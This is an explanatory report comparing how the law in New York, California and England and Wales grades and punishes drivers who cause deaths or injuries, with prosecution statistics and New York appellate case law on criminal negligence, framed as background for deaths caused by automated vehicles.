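# How Drivers Are Punished for Road Deaths and Injuries, and What That Implies for Deaths Caused by Automated Vehicles

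## The offences and levels of fault involved in a fatal crash

Drivers who kill someone on the road rarely mean to. Legislators in the United States and in England and Wales have written separate offences for causing death by driving, and they rank them mostly by how badly the driver behaved, since the harm is always a death. Depending on the facts, a driver may go to prison for life, pay a traffic fine, or face no penalty while an insurer compensates the family. American criminal law is mostly state law, so the names of the offences and their penalties vary by state. New York and California, for example, differ a good deal.

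Legislators wrote these offences for human drivers, whose attention, sobriety and intentions a court can examine. A court cannot examine these in an automated driving system (technology that performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, without human supervision). Without knowing what happens to human drivers who cause deaths, it is hard to judge whether anyone would go to prison for a death that such a system caused.

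### One collision, changed one fact at a time

Take a driver who waits at a junction to turn left, turns, and hits a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The pedestrian, who had the walk signal, dies. The driver is sober, was going slowly, stops at once and calls for help. (In England, where traffic keeps left, the equivalent is a right turn.)

A driver who glances away for a second commits ordinary negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. That is enough for the family to win a civil claim, but usually not enough for a serious crime. England and Wales are stricter on paper, because causing death by careless driving is an offence there with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Careless driving covers a wide range of conduct. *Sentencing for causing death by driving*, a leaflet for bereaved families from the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines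 for judges, places misjudging another vehicle's speed or a moment's inattention while tuning the radio at the low end. The most serious careless driving borders on dangerous driving.

If the driver instead takes the turn at twice the speed limit, two further levels of fault become relevant, negligence and recklessness, which differ in what the driver was aware of. Many American definitions are based on the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a selection of the code's provisions, says people act negligently when they should be aware of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and their failure to perceive it is a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. People act recklessly when they know of such a risk and consciously disregard it.

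The Code's drafters called the lower level of fault negligence, which is an unfortunate term because they meant criminal negligence, and that requires a good deal more than the ordinary negligence of a civil claim. They were wary of punishing even criminal negligence, so where a statute names no level of fault, the Code requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness. The drafters deliberately made an exception for homicide. Their definition, reproduced in Open Casebook, a library of teaching materials for law students, includes causing a death negligently.

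New York's legislature adopted this scheme almost word for word. In the statutory text in Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part 3*, recklessness and criminal negligence both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave. The difference is whether the driver was aware of the risk. A driver who realised that the speed might kill somebody and carried on was reckless, while one who never noticed a danger that almost anyone else would have noticed was criminally negligent. Jurors have to infer awareness from the speed, the road and what the driver did and said. Recklessly causing a death is a class C felony in the New York State Senate's *Manslaughter in the second degree*, while causing one through criminal negligence is two classes lower, a class E felony, in the New York State Senate's *Criminally negligent homicide*. New York's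 courts do not accept even the lower charge for every fatal mistake.

English jurors would instead compare the same speeding driver's driving with that of a competent and careful driver. It counts as dangerous if it fell far below that standard and created an obvious risk. Prosecutors need not prove that the driver noticed the risk, but state of mind matters at sentencing. The Sentencing Council's guideline for judges, *Causing death by dangerous driving*, lists a deliberate decision to ignore the rules of the road among the factors that indicate the highest culpability, alongside racing and speed well above the limit.

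In California, "gross negligence" means roughly the same as criminal negligence, and there is no separate vehicular offence for the reckless driver. Implied malice is a higher level of fault. It means knowingly acting with conscious disregard for life, and it can turn an unintended killing into murder. Like recklessness, it depends on awareness, but jurors must also find that the act was by its nature dangerous to human life, and that the driver knew this and went ahead. Prosecutors have used it mainly against drunk drivers. New York has a narrow counterpart, under which reckless conduct that creates a grave risk of death and shows a "depraved indifference" to human life is second-degree murder.

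If the driver was instead travelling at a normal speed but drunk, prosecutors in New York do not have to prove a gross deviation from reasonable care. They can charge second-degree vehicular manslaughter, for which they must show that the driver was intoxicated or impaired by drugs, that the driver caused the death, and that the intoxication or impairment led to the fatal driving. Under the statute, in FindLaw's current text, once prosecutors have established the intoxication and the death, the court presumes the third element unless the defence rebuts it. Intoxication is usually measured by blood alcohol concentration (BAC). Driving at .08 grams per decilitre is illegal in every state, and Utah has a lower limit of .05, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

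Under the New York State Senate's *Vehicular manslaughter in the first degree* (2023), the charge rises to first degree if the driver had a BAC of .18 or more, a second person died, or the driver had been convicted of impaired driving in the past ten years. Reckless driving combined with one of those facts is aggravated vehicular homicide, a class B felony, under the New York State Senate's *Aggravated vehicular homicide*. The increase is steeper in England and Wales, where the same momentary carelessness carries a maximum of five years for a sober driver and life for a driver under the influence of drink or drugs.

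If the driver is sober but drives off, they commit a hit-and-run, which is a separate offence from whatever happened in the crosswalk. *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 600*, as published by Public.Law, requires a driver who knows, or has cause to know, that someone is hurt to stop, show a licence and insurance card, and give their name, address and policy details to a police officer and, if practical, to the injured person. If no officer is nearby, the driver must report to the nearest police station as soon as physically able. These duties apply regardless of who caused the crash, so a driver who was not at fault still commits a felony by leaving the scene if the injured person dies.

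In the last version, the driver recognises the pedestrian and steers at them. Prosecutors can then use the general law of homicide. Under the New York statute, as given in Law of Self Defense's *NY 125.20. Manslaughter in the first degree*, a driver who means to cause serious physical injury, and kills, commits first-degree manslaughter. A driver who means to kill commits murder, unless "extreme emotional disturbance" reduces the crime to manslaughter. The threshold for murder is lower in English law, where an intention to cause really serious harm is enough.

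### The offences and their maximum penalties

New York grades felonies by letter. The maximum sentence is life for class A, 25 years for B, 15 for C, seven for D and four for E, according to FindLaw's text of the sentencing statute, current to January 2026. The California terms in the table come from that state's Penal Code and Vehicle Code as they stood in 2025. The rows match only roughly across jurisdictions because English offences depend on the quality of the driving, while American ones depend largely on the driver's awareness.

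| What the driver did | New York | California | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glanced away | Failing to exercise due care: traffic infraction, $750 and 15 days | Vehicular manslaughter without gross negligence: 1 year | Causing death by careless driving: 5 years |
| Sped heavily, unaware of the risk | Criminally negligent homicide: 4 years | Gross vehicular manslaughter: 6 years | Causing death by dangerous driving: life |
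| Sped heavily, aware of the risk | Second-degree manslaughter: 15 years | Gross vehicular manslaughter: 6 years; with implied malice, second-degree murder: 15 years to life | Causing death by dangerous driving: life; manslaughter: life |
| Drove drunk | Vehicular manslaughter: 7 years (second degree) or 15 (first degree); aggravated vehicular homicide: 25 years | Vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated: 4 years, or 10 with gross negligence; with implied malice, second-degree murder: 15 years to life | Causing death by careless driving when under the influence: life |
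| Drove off | Leaving the scene of a fatal crash: 7 years and a $5,000 fine | Leaving the scene of a fatal crash: 4 years; 5 more on top of a gross or intoxicated manslaughter sentence | Failing to stop or report: 6 months |
| Meant to hit the victim | First-degree manslaughter: 25 years; second-degree murder: life | Second-degree murder: 15 years to life; first-degree murder: 25 years to life, or life without parole or death in special circumstances | Murder: mandatory life |

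First-degree manslaughter in New York carries up to 25 years because it is a class B felony, according to Justia's *2015 New York Laws* (2015). In England, the maximum of life for causing death by dangerous driving applies only to offences committed after 28 June 2022, and the maximum for earlier offences is 14 years. Two more English offences do not have their own rows in the table because they concern drivers who should not have been on the road. Causing death by driving while disqualified carries up to ten years, and causing death by driving while unlicensed or uninsured carries up to two.

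In New York, a driver who kills without any fault and drives away faces up to seven years in prison, while one who kills through criminal negligence and waits for the police faces at most four for the killing. In England and Wales, the driver at fault faces the longer maximum sentence, because leaving the scene is a minor offence by itself. It matters more as an aggravating factor when a judge sentences the driver for the death.

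Maximum sentences are also a poor guide to the sentence a judge will impose. In New York, a judge can give a first-time class D or E felon a fixed term of a year or less if the judge thinks a longer sentence would be unduly harsh. Those classes include criminally negligent homicide, the basic drunk-driving offence and leaving the scene. The Sentencing Council tells English families that maximum sentences are for rare cases of exceptionally high blame.

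### Four kinds of consequence

The driver in the crosswalk case can face prison, traffic fines, action against their driving licence and civil damages. Different people decide each of these, using different evidence.

A prosecutor first decides whether to charge the driver and with what offence. In New York, a grand jury, which is a panel of citizens, must normally approve a felony charge. At a trial for a serious offence, a jury decides guilt and a judge passes sentence. Prosecutors must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including the driver's state of mind where the offence requires one. English judges usually explain this standard by telling jurors that they must be sure of guilt.

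Traffic fines punish the breach of a road rule, such as failing to yield, and are small compared with the harm of a fatal crash. A police officer writes the ticket, and the driver can pay it or contest it before a judge or magistrate, without a jury. The criminal standard of proof generally still applies. In New York City, however, an administrative judge hears most moving violations and needs only "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the criminal and civil ones. A New York traffic infraction is not a crime and leaves no criminal record, even when somebody died.

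In the United States, suspending and revoking licences is largely the job of each state's motor vehicle agency. After a fatal crash, New York's agency can hold its own hearing and suspend or revoke the driver's licence, even if prosecutors bring no case and without proof beyond reasonable doubt. In England and Wales, criminal courts normally impose driving bans as part of the sentence, so a ban depends on a conviction. For causing death by dangerous driving, the Sentencing Council lists a minimum ban of five years, followed by a compulsory extended driving test. Judges must lengthen the ban by at least half of any prison term so that it does not expire while the driver is in prison.

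The victim's family brings the civil claim and receives the damages. Most of the money is compensatory damages, which make up for a loss, and it usually comes from an insurer. If a case reaches trial, a jury commonly decides it in the United States and a judge in England. The family has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a standard that American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Punitive damages, which are extra money to punish especially bad conduct, can require more. In California, for example, the family must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

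So a family suing the driver who glanced away has to prove less fault than a New York prosecutor would, and to a lower standard of proof. The family can still win if the driver is acquitted or never prosecuted.

### How many people die

An estimated 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is 6.7% fewer than the 39,254 who died in 2024. The agency estimates that 3,630 of the 2025 deaths were in California and 1,011 were in New York.

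Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, according to final government figures that TRL (2026), a transport research company, summarised in July 2026. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025* had put the total at 1,556. The total for England and Wales is somewhat lower, because Great Britain includes Scotland, which has its own courts and sentencing rules. The United States had about 11 deaths per billion vehicle miles, against four in Great Britain, so the fact that Americans drive far more explains only part of the difference in total deaths.

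*Official figures show patchy progress road safety*, a report in the trade magazine Highways, counts 364 pedestrians among the British deaths. In the United States, NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024. Only 18% of these, roughly 1,270, occurred at intersections, so crosswalk collisions are far from typical. The drivers are typically sober, and in an estimated 81% of fatal pedestrian crashes no driver had any alcohol in their blood.

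Many of the dead in these totals were drivers who crashed alone or caused the collision that killed them. In those cases there may be no surviving driver to charge, so none of the totals can be used as a count of possible defendants.

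## How often drivers who kill or injure are charged

Nobody knows what share of American drivers who kill someone face criminal charges. *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026), from the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), reports that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in 2025, but no agency appears to count how many of those drivers were prosecuted. New York's criminal justice agency, the US Department of Justice and the state and federal transport departments all told Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, that they did not track cases against drivers who kill pedestrians or cyclists.

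That leaves local counts, most of which journalists and campaigners have compiled from police releases, court files and news reports. They cover different years and kinds of victim, and most leave out people who died inside cars. In nearly all of them, most of the drivers faced no serious charge. Where details are available, the drivers who did face one had usually been drinking or had left the scene.

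### New York City and Long Island

The most recent New York count, *What Is A Life Worth In NYC?*, comes from Streetsblog, a news site that argues for safer streets. It covers ten crashes in January 2025 in which a driver killed a pedestrian in New York City and police identified the driver. Seven of the ten drivers were charged, all with failing to yield to a pedestrian under a city law and one also with driving without a licence. None was charged with vehicular homicide or criminally negligent homicide. In two of the three cases without charges, part of the reason was what police said the victim had done. One had allegedly crossed against the light, and the other had "entered the roadway".

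The reporters chose January 2025 because police had had enough time to finish their investigations and refer the cases to prosecutors, so unfinished cases should not distort the result much. Ten deaths is a tiny sample, though, and a single homicide charge would have raised the rate from zero to 10%. The result is at least consistent with an older, broader figure from Transportation Alternatives, a New York group that campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport. The group reported in 2015 that the city's district attorneys brought homicide charges against fewer than 7% of drivers who caused fatal crashes.

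By Newsday's count, drivers in Long Island's two suburban counties killed at least 135 people in 2019 and 2020, 114 of them pedestrians and 21 cyclists. Prosecutors brought cases against 20 drivers, or about 15%.

Some of the other drivers had probably done nothing wrong. In the preliminary crash data that Newsday used, an error by the pedestrian or cyclist contributed to 38% of the crashes, and conditions such as a slippery road contributed to 13%. In the remaining 49%, or about 66 deaths, the listed factors were ones such as distraction, speeding and failure to yield. The prosecution rate doubles to about 30% if only those deaths are counted.

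All but one of the 20 cases involved a charge of leaving the scene or of driving after drinking or taking drugs. The other 116 or so deaths led to one prosecution. An automated driving system cannot be drunk, so the closest human comparison is a sober driver who stays at the scene. On Long Island, such a driver was almost never prosecuted. The exact rate is unknown because Newsday did not report how many of the other drivers had fled without being caught.

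Suffolk County prosecuted 13 drivers over 72 deaths (18%), and Nassau County prosecuted seven over 63 (11%). But Nassau still had three investigations open, and if all three had led to charges, its rate would have been 16%.

### Older counts from other places

The other American counts are at least about seven years old, and some are more than fifteen. Laws, prosecutors and police practice may have changed since then, so the counts may not show how often drivers are charged today.

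In Philadelphia, the local bicycle coalition examined 95 deaths from 2017 and 2018 and found that 16% of the drivers had faced a felony charge, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia drivers rarely prosecuted for crashes that kill pedestrians, cyclists*. The deaths were a sample because the police said they lacked the resources to provide information on every case. The coalition could not find out what had happened in 46% of the sampled cases, and 16% is correct only if none of those drivers faced a felony charge. If they were charged at the same rate as the rest, the true figure was about 30%.

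The Philadelphia district attorney's office's own figures cover all victims, including people in cars. The office charged 45 people with homicide by vehicle over the same two years. The city had about 100 road deaths a year, so that is a little over one such charge for every five deaths. The office charged another 153 people under Pennsylvania's hit-and-run law for crashes involving death or injury.

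The most thorough of the older counts, Star Tribune's *In crashes that kill pedestrians, the majority of drivers don't face charges* (2016), covers the 95 pedestrian deaths in Minneapolis, St Paul and their suburbs between 2010 and 2014. Reporters traced each death through death certificates, police reports and court records. They found that 28 drivers were charged and convicted. Most of the convictions were for misdemeanours (lesser crimes) ranging from speeding to careless driving. Excluding the five hit-and-run drivers whom police never found raises the conviction rate only from 29% to 31%.

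The Center for Investigative Reporting counted 434 pedestrian deaths in five San Francisco Bay Area counties over the five years to about 2013, and found the driver at fault in 238. Most of those 238 drivers never faced charges, according to *Bay Area drivers face few consequences in pedestrian deaths*, a summary by the local radio station KALW. This measure is more informative than a charging rate based on all deaths because it excludes drivers who were not at fault.

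A count for the Washington region, adjusted in the same way, gives a higher percentage. *Drivers who kill people on bikes often don’t get prosecuted*, published on the planning and transport site Greater Greater Washington, covers 109 fatal bicycle crashes since 1971. The driver was at fault in 32 of them, according to federal crash data or news reports, and 15 of those drivers (47%) faced criminal charges. The crashes span four decades or more, during which attitudes to drunk driving changed a great deal, so the percentage does not describe any particular period.

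One of the few newer counts comes from Halifax in Canada, where the criminal law is different. The Signal, a news site produced by journalism students, found that drivers killed 20 pedestrians there between January 2018 and December 2025, and that three of those drivers faced criminal charges. Police had classed the driving as aggressive in eight of the collisions. In one case without a criminal charge, a driver turning right on a red light hit a 68-year-old woman in a marked crosswalk. She died a week later, and the driver received a ticket for failing to yield.

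### What separates the drivers who face charges

Drunk driving and fleeing the scene account for most of the difference. Nine of the 15 prosecuted drivers in the Washington count were charged with hit-and-run (four), drunk driving (two) or both (three). The other six had been distracted, run a red light, driven much too fast, failed to yield or overtaken unsafely. Of the nine drivers around Minneapolis who received more than three months in custody, eight had been drunk or had fled, and the ninth had driven with a medical condition that made driving unsafe.

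Drunk driving and fleeing the scene may also help explain why neighbouring places have such different rates. In Montgomery County, Maryland, eight of the nine drivers blamed for killing cyclists were convicted. In Washington, D.C., prosecutors charged two out of ten. Greater Greater Washington suggested that Maryland's cases involved more drunk drivers and hit-and-runs, which are easier to prosecute, and doubted that Maryland took the deaths more seriously. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether that is right.

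Prosecutors also need evidence, and they do not always have it, even when someone has died. Carol Wiggins died after a driver hit her in a crosswalk in Watertown, Minnesota, in 2011. The driver had not been drunk, speeding or using a phone, and did not get even a traffic ticket. The county attorney told the Star Tribune that it was dark and the driver had not seen her. In 2014, a van mounted a pavement in Minneapolis, reportedly at high speed, and killed a man who was looking at a hire bike. The driver fled, and police later arrested him. He blamed the steering, and prosecutors said they could not prove that he had used alcohol or drugs and could not rule out a mechanical fault. Two years later, he had not been charged.

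Many cases never reach a prosecutor. The Minneapolis city attorney said only a small fraction of these cases reached her office, partly for lack of evidence.

Charges also depend on which offences are available. In September 2020 South Dakota's attorney general, Jason Ravnsborg, hit and killed a man at the side of a highway while driving home from a party fundraiser. Prosecutors charged him only with misdemeanours, each with a maximum of 30 days in jail and a $500 fine. A member of the prosecution team told WGCU (2021), a public radio station, that they could not charge him with vehicular homicide because in South Dakota the driver must be intoxicated. They could not prove recklessness either, which the prosecutor called "an extremely high burden".

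South Dakota has no offence of negligent homicide, according to *Neighboring states have harsher charging options for sober drivers who kill people* (2022) by SDPB, the state's public broadcaster. In 1989 a 19-year-old turned a tractor left across the path of an oncoming car that had the right of way, killing the car's driver. A judge dismissed the manslaughter charge, and the state's supreme court upheld the dismissal because nothing suggested that the teenager was aware of the risk. The prosecutor complained that careless driving was the only charge left. Legislators had not changed the law by 2022, and SDPB found that Ravnsborg's charges were similar to those in comparable crashes.

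Sober drivers do not always face serious charges where the law allows them. Montana and North Dakota make negligent homicide a felony, and Iowa, Minnesota, Nebraska and Wyoming have vehicular homicide laws that can apply to sober drivers. But lawyers in these neighbouring states told SDPB that felony charges against sober drivers were not very common. In New York, sober drivers can be charged with criminally negligent homicide, but the courts' informal "rule of two" generally requires two separate driving faults, which makes the charge hard to sustain.

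Drivers who do face charges are usually convicted. In the Washington count, 13 of the 15 prosecutions had a known result, and all 13 ended in conviction. All three of the Halifax drivers were convicted. On Long Island, 12 of the 20 had pleaded guilty and the other eight cases were still pending. The most likely explanation is that prosecutors mostly bring cases they expect to win, which would mean that most drivers who avoid punishment do so when prosecutors decide not to charge them, rather than at trial. Bay Area prosecutors said they often declined to bring charges because they believed a jury would never convict.

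### What the percentages measure

The counts differ in what they include as a charge, which can greatly change the rate. In New York City, seven of the ten drivers faced some charge but none faced a homicide charge, so the rate could fairly be given as 70% or zero.

| Place and years | Deaths or drivers counted | What counted as charged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, January 2025 | 10 pedestrian deaths with an identified driver | Any charge | 7 (70%); no homicide charges | Streetsblog |
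| Long Island, 2019–20 | 135 pedestrian and cyclist deaths | Prosecution by a district attorney | 20 (15%) | Newsday |
| Philadelphia, 2017–18 | Sample of 95 pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist deaths | Felony charge | 16%; outcome unknown in 46% | WHYY |
| Minneapolis–St Paul area, 2010–14 | 95 pedestrian deaths | Charge and conviction, including for speeding | 28 (29%) | Star Tribune |
| Bay Area, five years to about 2013 | 238 at-fault drivers in 434 pedestrian deaths | Any charge | Fewer than half | KALW |
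| Washington region, since 1971 | 32 at-fault drivers in 109 cyclist deaths | Criminal charge | 15 (47%) | Greater Greater Washington |
| Halifax, Canada, 2018–25 | 20 pedestrian deaths | Criminal charge | 3 (15%) | The Signal |

The denominators differ just as much. A rate based on all deaths includes drivers who could not have avoided the collision and drivers whom police never found. A rate based on at-fault drivers excludes the first group, but it depends on who decided fault and how. Police often have only the driver's account because the victim is dead. If that leads them to blame victims too readily, too few drivers are counted as at fault and the charging rate looks too high.

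Some of the counts also come from people who want more prosecutions. The Philadelphia figures are from a cycling group, and Streetsblog and Greater Greater Washington are not neutral about cars. Their definitions are worth checking, but the underlying facts are mostly in public records, and newspapers that weren't campaigning on the issue found much the same thing on Long Island and around Minneapolis. Averaging the table would not give a reliable figure for the United States. It is safer to conclude that felony charges were uncommon in the places studied, and rare for sober drivers who stayed at the scene.

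### A rough ratio for England and Wales

England and Wales do have a national count of prosecutions. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Statistics quarterly* (2026) reports 450 prosecutions in 2025 for motoring offences that caused a death, the same number as in 2024. That is 26% above the 2022 low, which works out to about 357.

The prosecution figures cover England and Wales, so Scotland's deaths must be subtracted from the British total. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives 1,602 deaths for 2024, and Transport Scotland's *Key Reported Road Casualties Scotland 2025* gives 160 for Scotland. That leaves 1,442 in England and Wales, so there were about 31 prosecutions for every 100 deaths. The same calculation for 2025, using TRL's British total and a provisional Scottish one, gives 1,404 deaths and 32 prosecutions for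 every 100 deaths.

Counting sentenced drivers gives a lower ratio. Courts in England and Wales reportedly sentenced 1,731 drivers over fatal crashes between 2020 and 2024, or about 346 a year. That is 24 sentenced drivers for every 100 deaths if 2024 was a typical year for deaths. It probably was fairly typical, since fewer people died during the pandemic and slightly more died in 2023. The Ministry of Justice publishes the official data behind counts of this kind in its Outcomes by Offence tool, with the *Criminal Justice System statistics quarterly*. The reported total is at least plausible given the Ministry's prosecution figures, because 346 sentences a year is a little below the lowest annual number of prosecutions and some defendants are acquitted.

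Neither ratio is a prosecution rate. Both divide defendants by deaths, so a prosecuted driver who killed three people adds one defendant and three deaths. The deaths also include drivers who died in crashes they had caused. The two counts can cover crashes from different years, since a driver sentenced in 2020 may have crashed in 2018. The prosecution total covers only motoring offences that caused a death, so it leaves out drivers charged with murder or manslaughter and those charged only with ordinary careless driving or failing to stop.

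The difference between the two ratios is also not an acquittal rate. The Ministry advises against dividing convictions by prosecutions because it records the two stages separately. The AA's *Drivers in court 2024* quotes the official advice that statisticians cannot follow a defendant through the courts. The conviction may come in a later year than the prosecution, or the main offence may have changed by then.

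Even if every driver who committed an offence were charged, the charging rate would be well below 100%, because a death does not prove bad driving. The Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, tells its lawyers in *Road Traffic* that an injury or death does not by itself turn a collision into careless driving, or careless driving into dangerous driving.

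An older British count is closer in design to the American ones. It uses figures from ten police forces, obtained by the charity Cycling UK and reported by The Independent, and covers 209 cyclist deaths between 2007 and 2017. Prosecutors charged 86 drivers, or 41%, with causing death by careless or dangerous driving. That is well above the 15% on Long Island and the 16% in Philadelphia. One likely reason is the English offence of causing death by careless driving, which has no close equivalent among American felonies. *Causing Death by Careless driving* (2018), from RoadPeace, a charity for road crash victims, describes how the law until just over a decade earlier treated careless driving the same whether it caused a death or a dent. The samples are too different to say how much of the gap the offence explains.

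### Crashes that injure without killing

Far more people survive crashes than die in them, but much less is known about whether drivers are charged when the victim survives. Around Minneapolis, drivers hit pedestrians in 3,069 crashes over the five years that the Star Tribune examined. The reporters traced the 95 deaths, but their count doesn't include what happened to the drivers in the nearly 3,000 other crashes.

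New York City's right-of-way law makes it a crime to injure a pedestrian by failing to yield, with a maximum fine of $250 and up to 30 days in jail. The seven drivers in January 2025 faced this same charge, because it applies whether the pedestrian lives or dies. According to Streetsblog, it was the most serious charge in 33 cases in 2023, out of hundreds of thousands of reported crashes of all kinds. Fourteen of those drivers paid a fine and two received the 30-day sentence.

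Seven cases in January 2025 from fatal crashes alone is a much higher rate than 33 cases in a year. Prosecutors may have started to use the law more often, or that month may have been unusual. The two figures also come from different records, and the court statistics list only cases in which this was the top charge. On either figure, a driver who injures a pedestrian in New York City is very unlikely to be prosecuted under the law.

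Other states vary in how much an injury adds to the possible penalty. In South Dakota the maximum penalty for careless driving is the same whether or not anyone is hurt. In Montana it rises from a $100 fine to six months in jail and a $5,000 fine if the driver seriously injures or kills someone. In 2015 Minnesota raised the penalty for reckless drivers who cause great bodily harm, after legislators resisted a proposal to cover careless drivers too. Prosecutors had not used the new charge by May 2016.

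In England and Wales, a careless driver who caused life-changing injuries used to face the same charge as one who scraped a parked car. The maximum penalty was a fine, with penalty points and, very rarely, a driving ban, according to a solicitor in Irwin Mitchell's *Causing serious injury by careless driving* (2022). Since 28 June 2022, prosecutors have been able to charge such drivers with causing serious injury by careless driving, which carries up to two years in prison. The offence was too new for the Sentencing Council's *Motoring Statistical Bulletin* to include any sentences for it. The Ministry of Justice's latest bulletin does not list prosecutions for it separately, and includes causing injury by dangerous driving in a broad group of "other" motoring offences.

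The available totals give only a loose upper limit on how often drivers who kill or injure are charged. Prosecutors brought 19,784 cases of driving without due care in 2024, according to the AA, down from 22,456 in 2022. Police-reported figures show that about 122,500 people were hurt or killed on the roads of England and Wales in 2024. Even if every prosecution had followed a death or injury, there would have been about one for every six casualties. Many must have followed crashes in which nobody was hurt, or bad driving that caused no crash. Prosecutions for dangerous driving are fewer, although they rose by 34% in 2025 to a record 4,700.

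Prosecution is even less likely when the driver leaves the scene. The Metropolitan Police recorded at least 106 hit-and-run collisions between drivers and cyclists in London in 2025, according to figures obtained by the radio station LBC and reported by the cycling news site road.cc. The police made no arrests, and the four drivers who faced prosecution had all come forward voluntarily.

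## Why ordinary carelessness rarely becomes a crime

The police, a prosecutor, a judge or a jury can end a case against a sober driver, and most cases end before anyone brings a serious charge. Prosecutors often say jurors sympathise too much with drivers. In New York, judges have been at least as big an obstacle. They read the offence of criminally negligent homicide so narrowly that a single mistake hardly ever qualifies, however many people it kills, and prosecutors have to choose their charges accordingly.

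### What investigators can prove

Speed is often the easiest thing to prove. When a 17-year-old lost control of an SUV on a country road in Sullivan County, New York, in 2004, a state trooper measured the marks its tyres left as it spun and calculated that it had been going at 70 to 72 miles per hour. But tyre marks cannot show what colour a traffic light was or where the driver was looking.

Maureen McCormick, who ran the units that prosecute vehicular crimes in Brooklyn and later in Nassau County, described the problem in *Maureen McCormick*, an interview by Brad Aaron for Streetsblog. Late at night, a driver with a bad record of speeding and running lights hits and kills a pedestrian at a junction. The driver is sober and stays at the scene. Nobody saw the signal, and the crash reconstruction cannot establish the car's speed. Even if prosecutors are sure that the driver ran the light,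 they cannot bring charges.

Weak evidence also explains most of the decisions not to charge in Justice Inspectorates' *A Report on the Thematic Review of the Advice, Conduct and Prosecution*, a 2002 review of how the Crown Prosecution Service handled fatal crashes. English prosecutors first ask whether the evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction, and only then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The inspectors read 65 files in which prosecutors had advised against any charge, and the public interest came up in only two. The inspectors thought prosecutors had made the right decision on the evidence in 64 of the 65. The files were not limited to sober drivers, and they predate the offence of causing death by careless driving, which has since made some of these cases easier to prosecute.

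### How New York's judges define criminal negligence

New York defines criminal negligence as a grossly careless failure to notice a serious risk. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, has read this definition more narrowly than its literal wording, which could cover a driver who simply did not look.

The court's best-known early decision, *People v Haney* (1972), concerned a much worse version of the crosswalk collision. Booker Haney allegedly drove through a red light on Staten Island at about 52 miles per hour and killed Angela Palazzo, who had just got off a bus and was crossing with a green light. Two lower courts found only ordinary negligence and dismissed the charge, but the Court of Appeals reinstated it. The judges wrote in their opinion, reproduced by Open Casebook, that legislators had created the offence to make people think about the consequences of their conduct.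 They also warned that a careless act does not become a crime merely because somebody dies.

Daniel Boutin drove a truck into a police car that had stopped in the right-hand lane of a foggy interstate with its emergency lights flashing. A state trooper and another man died. Boutin was driving near the speed limit, possibly below it, and neither he nor his passenger noticed the lights until it was too late. A jury convicted him after saying three times that it could not agree. In 1990 the Court of Appeals threw out the conviction because he had failed to notice a danger but had done nothing to create one.

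That distinction is hard to find in the statute, which defines the offence mainly by the driver's failure to notice the risk. The judges drew it by comparing the offence with reckless manslaughter. In their view, both require the same dangerous conduct and differ only in whether the driver was aware of the risk. Prosecutors must therefore first show conduct that was seriously dangerous in itself, such as speeding through a red light, before the driver's failure to notice the risk becomes relevant.

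The leading modern case, *People v Cabrera* (2008), arose from the SUV crash in Sullivan County. Brett Cabrera, who was 17 and sober, was driving four other teenagers to a lake, and three of them died. The speed limit was 55 mph, and a sign before the bend recommended 40. He was carrying more passengers than his junior licence allowed, and none of them had a seat belt on. A jury convicted him, and he had served his prison sentence by the time the Court of Appeals dismissed the homicide counts by four votes to three. Judge Susan Read wrote for the majority that it takes "some additional affirmative act" to turn speeding into the dangerous speeding that counts as criminal negligence. Accelerating in the face of an obvious risk would be enough. The majority considered Cabrera blameworthy for badly misjudging a difficult road, but did not consider the mistake criminal.

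The three dissenters thought jurors could reasonably have concluded that Cabrera crossed the double yellow line to take the bend like a racing driver. The majority answered that prosecutors had instead told the jury that he failed to perceive the risk. The intermediate appeal court had upheld the convictions by three votes to two, so the twelve appeal judges across both courts split six to six.

A year later, the lower courts also disagreed about a U-turn on a Brooklyn parkway. James McGrantham, who was sober and not speeding, drove up an exit ramp by mistake at about 2.30 in the morning. Facing the wrong way, he turned slowly across all three westbound lanes. He had almost finished when a motorcycle hit his door, killing its 20-year-old rider. The trial judge dismissed the homicide charge. In *People v McGrantham* (2008), three of the four judges in the Appellate Division, Second Department,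 reinstated it because they thought he could have turned round on the shoulder. They noted that he had blamed the crash on "my own stupidity". The fourth judge thought that the signs were confusing and that McGrantham had no clear way to reach the shoulder.

In *People v McGrantham* (2009), the New York Court of Appeals unanimously dismissed the homicide charge. McGrantham's decision "was not wise", the judges wrote, but it lacked the "moral blameworthiness" that the offence requires. They let a charge of reckless driving stand. Despite its name, this misdemeanour does not require the awareness of risk that makes a killing reckless, so it was enough that McGrantham might have unreasonably endangered other road users.

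When judges dismiss a charge before trial, as they did here, they have to assume that the prosecution's evidence is true. They decided that what the driver allegedly did would not be criminal negligence even if prosecutors proved all of it.

The number of deaths makes no difference to this test. In 2015 Carlos Pino, a limousine driver, picked up eight passengers at a Long Island winery and made a U-turn at the next intersection. He had stopped and seen nothing coming, but a vehicle waiting to turn partly blocked his view. A pickup truck hit the limousine side-on, and four of his passengers died. In *People v Pino* (2018), the Appellate Division, Second Department, agreed that there was no case for criminally negligent homicide. It also dismissed the reckless driving charge, because it read that offence as requiring "a reckless disregard of the consequences", a stricter test than the Court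 of Appeals had applied to McGrantham.

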